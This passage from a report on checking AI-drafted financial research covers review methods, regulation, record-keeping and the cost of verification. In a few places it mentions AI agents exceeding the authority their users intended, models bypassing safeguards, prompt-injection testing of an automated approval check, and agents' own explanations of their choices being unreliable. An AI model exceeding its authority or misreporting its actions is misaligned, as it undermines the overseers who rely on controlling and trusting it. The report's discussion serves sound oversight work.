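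If the reviewer spends the remaining four minutes on two of the other 42 claims, the chance of finding an error among those 42 is only about 5%. When an error is equally likely to be in any claim, ten targeted checks and ten random ones each have a 20% chance of finding it, so targeting doesn't find more errors overall. The errors that targeted checks find are the ones that could change the conclusion, but more minor errors reach the reader.

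The reviewer can identify the important claims by asking how wrong each figure would have to be to change the conclusion. A small error in AT&T's free cash flow, for example, would not have changed the conclusion about its dividend. The list of important claims should also include any that are missing from the draft, because checking only the figures it contains would not reveal them.

Outputs can also be selected for review by the software's confidence. *Learning from Accountants* (2026) recommends this for invoices, with the AI handling routine cases and people concentrating on the difficult ones. This method suits work where low confidence does indicate errors and an experienced person responds to it. However, a figure misread with high confidence would never reach a person.

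*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested targeted checking with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up a limited number of lines in company accounts. Each faulty draft was based on those accounts and contained one planted error. With one lookup, the reviewer found 32% of the errors, compared with the 15% expected from a random choice. It found 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine, so the first lookup added about four times as much to the share found as each later one did on average. The test used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, and human reviewers may choose different lines to check.

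### Making review more than a formality

If a reviewer reads the draft first, they will probably search the filing for the draft's figures, find them and stop. Opening the filing first lets them write down what a good note has to contain before the draft influences them. For Home Depot, that list would have included the comparable sales growth that the memo listed as not disclosed. Researchers don't appear to have tested this order with analysts. The nearest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues' experiments with models, in which replacing a document with its summary often changed the investment decision.

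The reviewer should then recompute the key figures from numbers they found themselves, because repeating the draft's calculation would have confirmed the wrong total for Texas Instruments. This can be quick if the draft gives the page for each input. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations of an AI's answer reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the whole task, but in other research explanations increased it. For checking a figure, a page reference is more useful than a paragraph of reasoning, which mainly gives the reviewer more to read.

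Having reviewers write their own conclusion first has better experimental support. The reviewer writes two or three sentences on what the quarter means for the company before reading the draft's recommendation, then compares the two. Psychologists call a step that makes people think before accepting an answer a *cognitive forcing function*. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance.

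People can become attached to their first answer. The experts who checked EduPanel already had their own ratings and rarely revised them, even when the system's were correct. A reviewer who disagrees with a draft should therefore return to the source to find out why before replacing the draft's conclusion with their own.

A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by changing a few figures in copies of real drafts and counting how many of the changes they find. If a reviewer finds 15 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 75%, although with so few planted errors the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. The firm can also use this rate to estimate how many errors remain in real drafts. If the same reviewer finds six real errors, the estimated total is 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8, so about two remain.

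That estimate holds only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, and Litvak warns that nobody knows how closely his planted errors resemble those in real papers. A firm should therefore plant the kinds of errors its own assistant makes, including omissions.

Planting errors is a well-established way to test reviewers. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, used planted errors in AI-written plans for five writing tasks. Such studies measure reviewers' performance, but they don't show that the possibility of a planted error makes people check ordinary drafts more carefully. The firm also has to keep the altered copies out of the publishing system, or a false figure could reach a client.

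Pausing the work at set stages lets a reviewer catch an error before later steps build on it. An assistant could stop after extracting the figures so the analyst can confirm the eight important ones before the model calculates growth rates and writes the text. Some of Anthropic's finance templates already stop for a person's approval. None of the studies described here compares work with and without such pauses. Too many pauses would lead reviewers to approve without checking. Two may be enough for a quarterly note, one after the figures are extracted and one before publication. Given the problems with Deloitte's footnotes, the second should come after every edit, including the formatting of references.

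## Who is responsible and what records must be kept

If a published research note contains a wrong figure, regulators hold the firm and the people who signed the note responsible, even if a model wrote the sentence. The firm's and signers' duties come from *binding rules*, which regulators can enforce with penalties such as fines, and *guidance*, which describes what regulators expect or recommend. A firm that ignores guidance usually faces penalties only if it also breaks a rule. Most of what regulators have written about generative AI is guidance. The binding rules on research notes are older, and few of them mention AI.

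### From draft to publication in the United States

Suppose the retail analyst works for a US brokerage firm that publishes the note to clients. FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, confirms that FINRA's rules and the securities laws apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The main duties extend from drafting the note to archiving it.

| Step | Duty | Source | Binding? |
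|---|---|---|---|
| The firm gives analysts an assistant | Run a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business | FINRA Rule 3110 | Yes |
| | Test the tool, log prompts and outputs, and track model versions | FINRA's 2026 oversight report | No |
| The analyst prepares the note | Follow procedures meant to ensure that facts come from reliable information and that any recommendation has a reasonable basis | FINRA Rule 2241 | Yes |
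| The analyst signs the note | Certify that it reflects the analyst's personal views | SEC Regulation AC | Yes |
| A supervisor approves the note | Approve it before first use if more than 25 retail investors will receive it within 30 days | FINRA Rule 2210 | Yes |
| The firm publishes the note | Make sure it is fair, balanced and not misleading | FINRA Rule 2210 | Yes |
| The firm archives the note | Keep it, along with other business communications, generally for at least three years | SEC Rule 17a-4 | Yes |

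Rule 2241, which covers research on shares, comes closest to a legal standard for verification. It requires written procedures that are "reasonably designed", so one wrong figure doesn't prove a breach. But a firm would have trouble defending its procedures as reasonable if it knew that its AI assistant's memos often contained errors and still let analysts publish them without opening the filing.

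Rule 2210 also requires the firm to record who approved a communication, when they approved it, and the source of any statistical table or chart. A firm that publishes a chart of the retailer's net sales must therefore already record where the numbers came from, whether or not an assistant drew the chart.

These rules on research reports don't cover a memo that an analyst at a fund writes for a portfolio manager. But the fund's adviser still has a fiduciary duty to act in its clients' interest, and SEC examiners can ask how its use of AI fits with that duty. The examiners released their priorities for the coming year on 23 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026), they will assess whether firms' use of AI meets existing duties and matches what firms have told investors. If a fund's brochure promises that analysts verify all AI output,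 examiners can compare that promise with what the analysts do.

National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine* (2026) lists fraud detection, back-office work, compliance with certain rules, and trading as the internal uses, so research drafting doesn't seem to be a top priority for examiners.

### What the analyst certifies

Regulation AC (Analyst Certification) requires a brokerage firm's research report to include the analyst's certification that it accurately reflects their personal views about the companies and securities it covers. The analyst must also state in the report whether any part of their pay is related to its specific recommendations or views.

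The regulation defines a research analyst as a natural person primarily responsible for preparing the report's content. A model therefore can't certify a report, and a firm can't publish one for which no person is responsible. The certification doesn't require the analyst to have written the text, so an analyst may sign a model's draft if it expresses their own views.

The analyst certifies that the views in the report are their own, not that the figures are correct. If an analyst studied Home Depot, agreed with the Codex memo's "constructive" view of the company and published the memo, the certification would be true despite the many wrong figures, though publishing them could still breach other rules. If the analyst had not formed a view of Home Depot, the certification would be false even if every figure were correct.

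An edit made after the analyst signs can also make the certification false. If a supervisor asks the assistant to soften the conclusion and the analyst never sees the new wording, the note may no longer express the analyst's view. The analyst should therefore certify the final version.

It is less clear whether a view is "personal" if the analyst formed it by reading an AI summary. The regulation has no test for where a view came from. In practice, an analyst who can explain the recommendation and defend it using the filing has a much stronger case that the view is personal than one who can only repeat the draft.

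CFA Institute's Standard V(A) requires members and candidates to be diligent and thorough, and to have a reasonable and adequate basis, supported by appropriate research, for any analysis or recommendation. Other standards require them to distinguish fact from opinion and to keep records that support their work. The institute can discipline those who breach its standards, though the standards are not law.

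Under the same standard, members who use someone else's research should make reasonable efforts to check that it is sound. They should arguably check an AI draft at least as carefully. An analyst would have a reasonable basis for a recommendation after checking the sources and assumptions behind it, but not after relying on the draft's fluent wording, regardless of how the investment later performed.

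### FINRA's advice on logs and agents

FINRA published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025. Its advice on monitoring is much more specific than the previous year's, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people review outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias.

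The report also covers AI agents for the first time. FINRA warns that they may act without human approval or exceed the authority their user intended, and that tasks with many steps can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to require human oversight, and how to track and limit the agent's actions.

FINRA presents all of this as things that firms "may want to consider". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) goes further than that wording, inferring that FINRA expects at least some human oversight, or adapted quality testing, to show that a firm's supervisory procedures are reasonable. The supervision rule behind FINRA's advice is binding, however. A brokerage firm may lawfully choose a different method from the one FINRA suggests, but it will struggle to show that it supervised the assistant if it keeps no record of how it did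 so.

Firms can also use a voluntary risk framework for AI in finance, developed by a public-private partnership with the US Treasury. *AI In The Crosshairs* (Young, 2026) describes it as an adaptation of NIST's general AI framework.

### US bank guidance leaves out generative AI

US banks also answer to the three federal bank regulators. From 2011, banks managed the risks of their models under guidance best known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026, as OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, lists the other documents they withdrew, including guidance on credit scoring models.

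The regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance because they consider such models "novel and rapidly evolving" (American Banker, 2026). The guidance would normally cover a statistical model that forecasts a retailer's sales, but not the assistant that writes the forecast into a note.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that tools covered by this exclusion are still subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance at banks. But supervisors haven't specified how they want banks to test the assistant.

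The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the FDIC, one of the three regulators, it sets no enforceable standards even for models within its scope, and non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism (RegReport, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). However, the consultancy KPMG (2026) notes that supervisors can still criticise a bank if its poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

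In April the regulators also said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models. A bank that writes its own testing standard for research assistants now should therefore expect to revise it.

### Hong Kong, the EU, Singapore and the UK

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) has addressed research more directly than the US regulators. Its circular on generative AI language models took effect when it was issued on 12 November 2024. The law firm Clifford Chance explains in *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) that the circular covers SFC-licensed firms and lists generating research reports among the ways they already use these models.

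The SFC treats a use as "high risk" if the model provides investment recommendations, advice or research to investors or clients, according to the law firm Linklaters. It expects extra safeguards for these uses, such as having a person in the loop and validating and regularly reviewing the model. The SFC's circular also makes senior management responsible for oversight throughout the system's life, according to Freshfields, another law firm.

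DigiconAsia points out that it is unclear where lower-risk internal use ends, because summarising documents inside the firm can affect what clients receive. The retail analyst's assistant might summarise an earnings call for the analyst only, but if the analyst then copies two sentences of the summary into a client note, the SFC could reasonably treat the assistant as a research tool. A firm can avoid classifying every request by applying the stricter safeguards to any assistant whose text might reach a client.

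Lawyers describe the circular's legal force differently. Clifford Chance calls it guidance on complying with existing obligations, while Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024) refers to "new requirements". A licensed firm would be unwise to treat it as optional, since the SFC would probably use it to judge whether the firm had met its obligations.

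Delegated Regulation 2016/958, which supplements the European Union's law against market abuse, sets binding rules for the text of investment recommendations. People who produce these recommendations must clearly distinguish facts from interpretations, estimates and opinions. They must also identify their important sources, point out any doubts about a source's reliability, label forecasts and price targets, and state the material assumptions behind them. The recommendation must name the people involved in producing it and give their job titles.

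The agent's answer on AT&T's dividend left out the 2% growth rate. If an analyst used that forecast in a published recommendation and the growth rate mattered to the conclusion, this rule would require the note to state it. The regulation dates from 2016 and has no separate category for AI-written text, so that text has to meet the same standard as an analyst's.

Singapore has the newest rules of the four, although they are guidelines. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued them on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from October 2027, and those on controls such as testing and human oversight by October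 2028. MAS will consult again in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for AI agents.

Firms remain accountable for AI that outside companies build or run. A research firm in Singapore can't answer a complaint about a false figure by blaming the model's developer. It also has to keep an inventory of its AI uses, which should list each system's approved uses and the people accountable for it, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026).

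After consulting on a draft in November 2025, MAS clarified that firms may rely on existing committees if these provide adequate oversight. It also clarified that basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough if poor performance by the AI is unlikely to do material harm. MAS's examples of such uses include proofreading emails and summarising internal meeting notes. Using AI for a client note with a recommendation probably doesn't qualify, because a wrong figure could lead the client to buy or sell.

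The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI. On 19 October 2026 it published a set of examples, *AI in financial services* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer counts 20 short case studies and confirms that they create no new requirements (*FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*, 2026). The examples cover tools that staff use to support decisions, so they are relevant to research assistants as well as customer chatbots. The FCA reminds firms that they are responsible for the outputs of systems they buy as well as those they build.

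The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful, not a box-ticking exercise. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA found some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving AI uses, which left gaps in their documentation and audit trails. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises that a firm should also be able to explain who oversees its models day to day and who is ultimately accountable.

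Under the UK's senior managers regime, the FCA can take action against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in their area and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. It is unclear what counts as reasonable for AI, and BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that the FCA's findings do little to clarify this. A head of research can keep evidence that they asked for error rates and acted on them, but can't yet know whether the FCA would consider that enough.

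### A record that traces a wrong figure

A usable record lets someone who wasn't there work out how a sentence got into a note. Suppose the brokerage firm's note on the retailer says "Inventory was 2.0% lower than a year earlier", and three weeks after publication a client writes that this looks wrong.

The 10-Q lists inventory of $3,136 million at the end of the quarter, up from $2,940 million a year earlier, and $3,200 million at the start of the fiscal year. Inventory had therefore risen by 6.7% over the year, while sales grew by only 4.3%. The correct figure could be a sign that goods were selling more slowly than the retailer had expected, but the note gave readers the opposite impression. The firm opens the record.

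| Item | What the firm should save | What the record shows here |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The user's exact request and the standing instructions, with the time | The analyst asked how inventory had changed since the start of the year |
| Sources | Each document's version and the passages the assistant used | The assistant used the right 10-Q and the right table |
| Tool calls | Each tool's inputs and result | The calculator received 3,136 and 3,200, and returned −2.0% |
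| Model version | The exact model and its settings | The firm had not changed the model since the previous quarter |
| Edits | Every version of the text, with who changed it and when | The model wrote "than at the start of the fiscal year"; the analyst changed this to "than a year earlier" at 6:41 |
| Checks | The wording checked, the evidence, the verdict and the checker's version | After the edit, the program repeated the calculation but did not recheck the period, and marked the sentence as machine-checked |
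| Approver | The person's name, the time, the version approved and its intended use | A supervisor approved the edited note for clients at 7:05 |

The analyst introduced the error, and the checking program missed it. If the firm had saved only the prompt, the published note and the approval, it might have blamed the model and replaced it, which would not have prevented similar errors.

The fault in the checking program matters more than the one sentence, because it could affect any sentence edited after the first check. The firm can search its records for all such sentences and recheck their periods. This fits a brokerage firm's duty, described in National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons*, to establish the root cause and extent of any material problem, including staff misconduct, and any harm to customers.

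The firm has to save what the model and the tools returned. It can't rely on running the same request again, because the model may give a different answer, prices in a feed will have changed, and the provider may have withdrawn the old version of the model.

The record also has to show any later changes made to it. SEC Rule 17a-4 lets firms store the electronic records they are required to keep either in a form that nobody can rewrite or in a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that the original can be restored. Either method would also suit a firm's AI records, including those the rule may not cover.

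Agents make tracing harder. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) describes a January discussion in which FINRA warned that people may be unable to reconstruct an agent's behaviour, which complicates reviews after an incident. A log of tool calls shows that an agent opened one filing and ignored another, but not necessarily why. The agent can explain its choice if asked, but that explanation is new model output and may not describe the actual cause. Investigators should therefore give more weight to the logged actions than to the agent's account of them.

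### What an approval log can prove

The inventory record shows that a supervisor approved the note at 7:05, but not that the supervisor read the sentence. An approval log proves only that someone using a particular account pressed a button at a particular time, and no regulator discussed here has said what further evidence would establish that a proper review took place.

A log can sometimes show that no proper review took place. Someone who takes three minutes to approve a note with 50 claims can't have compared each claim with its source. A long review time doesn't show that the review was proper, because a reviewer can leave a note open for two hours and approve it unread. If a firm used review time as a target, reviewers would probably take longer without checking the notes any better.

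A record of what the reviewer did is better evidence of a careful review. A reviewer who rejects a claim, corrects a reporting period or writes down why a forecast seems too high has evidently engaged with the draft. But a careful review of a good draft may produce no corrections, so a firm can't treat a lack of edits as proof of carelessness. Rechecking a sample of approved notes is a fairer test because it measures the errors that the review missed.

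The law is also unsettled on how much of the assistant's work US brokerage firms must keep. *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (PYMNTS, August 2026) describes this as a familiar regulatory problem that the rapid adoption of AI has raised again. Rule 17a-4 covers communications about the firm's business, including internal memos. An AI draft that an analyst emails to a colleague very probably falls under it. A prompt that only the model received is harder to classify, because the rule was written for messages between people. FINRA suggests storing prompts and outputs, but this is only guidance and doesn't settle what the rule requires.

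Keeping every prompt and draft also has drawbacks. Prompts can contain confidential plans, and stored prompts are a target for thieves and can become evidence in lawsuits. A discarded draft with a wrong forecast could embarrass a firm even if it caught the error before publication. The case for keeping the full record is still strong for a note that reaches clients, because without it the firm may be unable to show that it caught the error. A shorter retention period may be reasonable for an analyst's casual questions that never lead to a document, if the firm's lawyers conclude that no rule requires a longer one.

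## How strict to be

Every check, approval and record takes staff time, and a firm doesn't have enough of it to apply the strictest version of each to every draft. Whether to check a particular claim depends on how the time the check takes compares with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error, *L* is the loss if someone relies on the wrong claim, and *c* is the cost of the check.

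The error rates in the memo study by Luo and colleagues suggest a *p* of about 1.5%. For illustration, suppose an analyst whose time costs $120 an hour needs two minutes to check a claim, so *c* is $4, and finds 90% of the errors, so *d* is 0.9. The check then pays if *L* is more than 4 ÷ (0.015 × 0.9), or about $300.

The result depends heavily on how well people check. If the analyst found only 44% of errors, as the experts who rated teaching videos did, the threshold would rise to about $600.

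How strict to be also depends on which checks the firm already makes. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for chains of AI agents. A stronger check is worth its extra cost only if that cost is less than the loss from an error multiplied by the chance of an error and by the increase in the chance of finding it. If a program already finds 60% of errors and adding the analyst's $4 check would raise this to 95%, the increase is only 35 percentage points, and the loss threshold becomes about $760.

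The same paper distinguishes between errors a step inherits and errors it introduces. Checking the inputs prevents only inherited errors. An analyst who confirms the figures before the model writes the note can still publish a mistake that the model adds while writing.

Once an error is found, someone still has to correct it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) accounts for the cost of redoing the work and the chance that the person also gets it wrong. If a correction costs $20 and succeeds 95% of the time, the original $300 threshold rises to about $330, which makes little difference for a single figure.

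### Where the formula fails

Firms rarely know *L*. Most wrong figures cost nothing because nobody acts on them, but a few are very expensive. If one wrong claim in a thousand leads to a loss of $1 million and the rest do no harm, the average loss is $1,000, and the check is worth making. But a firm that reviewed its last 200 errors would have about an 80% chance of finding no loss, and might conclude that checking was a waste of time.

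Errors are also linked. The formula counts a separate loss for each wrong claim, but three wrong figures from one misread table may do no more harm than one. A full check of a fifty-claim memo costs $200. If about 40% of memos contain an error and the check fixes 90% of those memos, it pays only if leaving a faulty memo uncorrected would cost more than about $560. Linked errors can also make checking more valuable, because one missed error can cause ten losses if ten analysts copy the same wrong figure into their valuation models.

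The person who decides whether to check may not bear the loss. When a client buys shares because of a wrong figure, most of the loss falls on the client, so a firm that counts only its own fines and lost business will check too little. The same conflict exists between a firm and its staff. In one example by Huang and colleagues, getting a task right instead of wrong is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so the worker can sensibly skip a check that the institution would want. In their model, more workers check when the institution rewards them for checks it can observe.

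False alarms also add to the cost. FinVerify, the rule-based checker, rejected 65 of 167 right answers in its hardest test. If an analyst spends $4 worth of time resolving each false alarm, that rate adds an average of about $1.50 to the cost of checking each claim.

### Four uses of the same draft

Suppose an assistant drafts a note on a retailer, and the note's conclusion depends on the inventory figure. The loss from a wrong figure varies with what the reader does with the note. The losses below are guesses, and the third column multiplies each by 1.5% and 90%.

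| Use | Loss if the figure is wrong | Value of a person's check | Tools | Label | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background reading | $50 | $0.68 | Read-only search of approved sources, calculator, price feed | "AI draft, unverified" | Automatic, where a matching XBRL figure exists |
| Internal memo | $1,000 | $13.50 | The same, plus saving drafts to the team's folder | A status beside each figure | Automatic, plus the analyst's check of the figures behind the conclusion |
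| Published research | $20,000 | $270 | The same as for a memo, with no email or publishing tool | Every factual claim checked by a named person, and the whole note approved for clients | The analyst checks every factual claim, a second person rechecks the main ones, and a supervisor approves the final version |
| Input to a trade | $200,000 | $2,700 | The same as for a memo, with no order-entry tool | Main inputs checked by a named person, with the time and source version, and approved for this trade | A second person recomputes the main inputs from the source, and a trader approves the order |

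For background reading, the analyst's $4 check costs more than it is worth, but an automatic check may still be worthwhile. If the automatic check costs 5 cents, finds 60% of errors and raises no false alarms, the threshold is about $6. At the false-alarm rate from FinVerify's hardest test, the threshold rises to about $175. On figures with matching XBRL data, FinVerify rejected only 17 of 501 right answers, which puts the threshold at about $20. The automatic check should therefore cover only figures with matching XBRL data.

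A second person's check is worth less than the first because fewer errors remain. If the first check finds 90% of the errors, a second check of the same quality is worth a tenth as much, or $1.35 for the memo, $27 for the published note and $270 for the trade. If it costs $4, it is worth doing only for the note and the trade. It is worth even less if the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

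The $1,000 for the memo applies only to figures that could change its conclusion. The analyst can leave minor ones to the program. The firm can't tell which figure in a published note a client will use, so it has reason to check them all.

The $200,000 loss on the trade would be 2% of a $10 million position. A fund that takes much smaller positions may need only one person's check. A fund that has to trade within minutes also loses money while it waits for checks, and should add that loss to *c*.

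If a portfolio manager wants to trade on a note meant as background reading, the stricter checks for a trade apply.

### Time spent rechecking

Several recent surveys suggest that checking AI output takes up much of the time that AI saves. The largest finance survey, which IDC conducted in February 2026 for the accounting software company Sage, covered 2,275 senior finance staff at small and mid-sized companies. *Finance Leaders Demand AI Transparency as 71% Reject Unexplained Decisions* (2026) reports that finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, validating and defending AI output.

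Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* compares this with other surveys. In one by Foxit, a document software company, executives said AI saved them about 4 hours 36 minutes a week and that they spent 4 hours 20 minutes validating its output. Other users saved 3 hours 36 minutes and spent 3 hours 50 minutes, a net loss of 14 minutes. *What's the ROI of AI?* reports a lower estimate from Workday's survey of 3,200 people, which found that correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor output took up 37% of the time saved. The estimates differ partly because Workday counted only time spent on poor output, while Foxit counted all validation.

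The survey closest to investment research is Hebbia's *7 in 10 Finance Teams Say AI Is Faster*, which covered 510 US finance professionals in April and May 2026. About 71% said AI had sped up their research and due diligence, but 59% rechecked or recreated its output most or all of the time. At firms that reported full trust in AI, that share was even higher, at 84%. Senior management often required a separate human-only audit, which 62% of respondents said added at least four days to a typical deal.

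Hebbia sells an AI system with citations as the solution to these delays, and Sage likewise promotes AI that explains its answers. All the figures are self-reported, and none of the surveys counts the errors that checking found, so they give a rough idea of *c* but don't show whether the checking was worthwhile. Mousicos (2026), in *Survey*, reports that small and medium-sized businesses that spent the most time reworking AI output also tended to report larger gains, though heavier use of AI could explain both.

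Firms can reduce the amount of checking without choosing what to check at random. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran four models on six document tasks from regulated finance and estimated how much of the output a person must review to keep the remaining errors below 1%. If the model gave only an answer, the reviewer had to check everything. If it also cited its source and stated its confidence, the reviewer could start with the least confident answers and stop after 49%. Having the model check its own work as well lowered this to 44% but took 2.3 times as long as the plain version.

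Ahuja concludes that only the self-checking version failed to keep errors within the limit, though it stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 cases, hardly fewer than the 17 for the version with citations and confidence. The 49% is also probably too low for research notes. Four of the six tasks used clean, synthetic documents. On summaries of real filings, a correct statement had a higher confidence score than a wrong one only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

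### Unapproved tools

If the approved assistant is too slow or limited, an analyst may turn to an unapproved chatbot. LexisNexis' *The Future of AI in Financial Services* reports that nearly half of financial services professionals use unauthorised tools at work despite widespread AI policies. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees, in which 59% used tools their company had not formally approved. Among executives and senior managers, the share was 93%.

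In January, IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reported that the security company BlackFog had surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US about unapproved AI tools. According to TechIntelPro, some 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without the IT department's oversight if their company offered no approved option, and 23% had shared financial or sales data through unapproved tools.

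This supports offering an approved assistant, but offering one doesn't stop employees from using personal AI tools. Dynamic Business quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who says that 88% of employees with access to a company AI system also use personal tools for work. Those who used both were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only the company's.

None of these surveys compares strict firms with lenient ones, so they don't show how much unapproved use strictness causes. Some employees may use unapproved tools because they prefer a familiar product. Employees also don't necessarily object to oversight. DIGIT reports that in a survey by Smarsh, a communications platform, 70% of financial services employees said they would feel more confident using AI if their firm captured and monitored all outputs. Fewer analysts may therefore turn to outside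 chatbots if a firm provides a useful assistant and logs its use than if it removes the assistant's useful tools. BlackFog and Smarsh both sell products that address the risks they describe.

### Approvals given by habit

Requiring approval for every action is less strict than it seems, because people soon approve without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the requests altogether.

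Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate could be correct. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls *auto mode*, blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

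The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also judged computer commands, and an analyst may be better at spotting a wrong margin. Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify its new default. Still, the decline within sessions is a warning for any firm that wants an analyst to approve every filing search an assistant makes.

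People pay more attention to some requests than others. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may have disliked those plans rather than found errors in them, but they evidently didn't approve plans automatically. A research firm could ask the analyst to approve the list of sources and the finished draft, and let read-only searches run without approval.

### Three positions on strictness

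Some people would limit AI to reading, drafting and advising. In The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, Danny Lohrfink, cofounder of the financial technology company Wealth.com, says AI should inform financial decisions but not execute them "fully unsupervised". His best argument is that a wire transfer can't be undone. When an error is irreversible, a log or later review can explain the loss but not prevent it.

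Several banks have taken this position on outside agents that act for customers. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said letting in just any such agent would be "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). According to The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, JPMorgan and Citigroup still allow some read-only access through approved data services. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

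The banks also have a commercial reason to block these agents, which could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more. According to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, paying 3% on the deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. The banks' policies are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the agents are, and have little bearing on an assistant that a bank's own analysts use.

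Others would make controls stricter when the consequences of an error are greater. In *AI Agents and the Future of Financial Decision-Making*, Hoffman (2026) argues that a signal that triggers more research needs less human review than one that triggers a trade. She works for AlphaSense, which sells research agents, but the formula supports her argument, since the loss in the two cases can differ a thousandfold. This approach is difficult because someone has to estimate the loss before knowing how readers will use the draft.

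Those estimates also go out of date. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and auditing, says firms should reassess their controls when they change the model, connect a new tool, alter a prompt or give an agent a broader task (quoted in Daly, 2026, *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*). The effort, he says, should depend on the risk.

Some firms vary access by user as well as by task. Goldman Sachs first encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications with AI coding tools, then restricted the tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists. BNY runs more than 400 AI-enabled solutions on a platform with central controls, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build*. In a survey cited in that article, 43% of finance chiefs whose firms were using or testing AI agents would give the agents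 moderate access with human approval, and none would give them full access.

The third position is to relax controls as the technology improves. Anthropic's best argument is that a control people ignore provides little protection, so replacing it with an automated one can improve safety and save time. Anthropic also reports a test by an outside company in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But the test used 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and 72 scenarios are too few to rule out a success rate of a few percent on new ones.

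For a research assistant, these positions conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic wants to remove routine approvals by people, but it keeps an automated check and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Lohrfink objects to unsupervised transfers and trades, but not to an assistant that drafts a note. They disagree about actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic would rely on a check that misses a small share of dangerous actions, while Lohrfink would not allow the actions at all. Since a trading tool saves so little time, a research firm has little reason to accept even a small risk from such actions.

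### Whether better models will make checking unnecessary

If a better model reduced *p* from 1.5% to 0.15%, the threshold for the analyst's $4 check would rise from about $300 to about $3,000. The check would no longer be worth doing for the internal memo in the table, but it would still be worth doing for the published note and the trade. Better models are therefore a good reason to drop some checks, but they may also change how carefully people check and how much AI output they use.

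People tend to miss rare errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people labelling images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half the targets when 10% of the images contained one, and errors in research notes are already much rarer than that. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of verifying output can therefore rise when the output is very accurate. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that firms must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate.

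More capable AI also encourages wider use. In a model by Huang and colleagues, it can lead workers who are poor at spotting its errors to hand over more work without checking it, and the quality of what they deliver can fall. The researchers illustrate the model with data on a clinician who read X-rays. With AI help, the clinician took about a third less time but matched the experts on 15 of 38 cases, compared with 17 when working alone. The two-case difference may be due to chance, and the example shows only how to fit the model to data.

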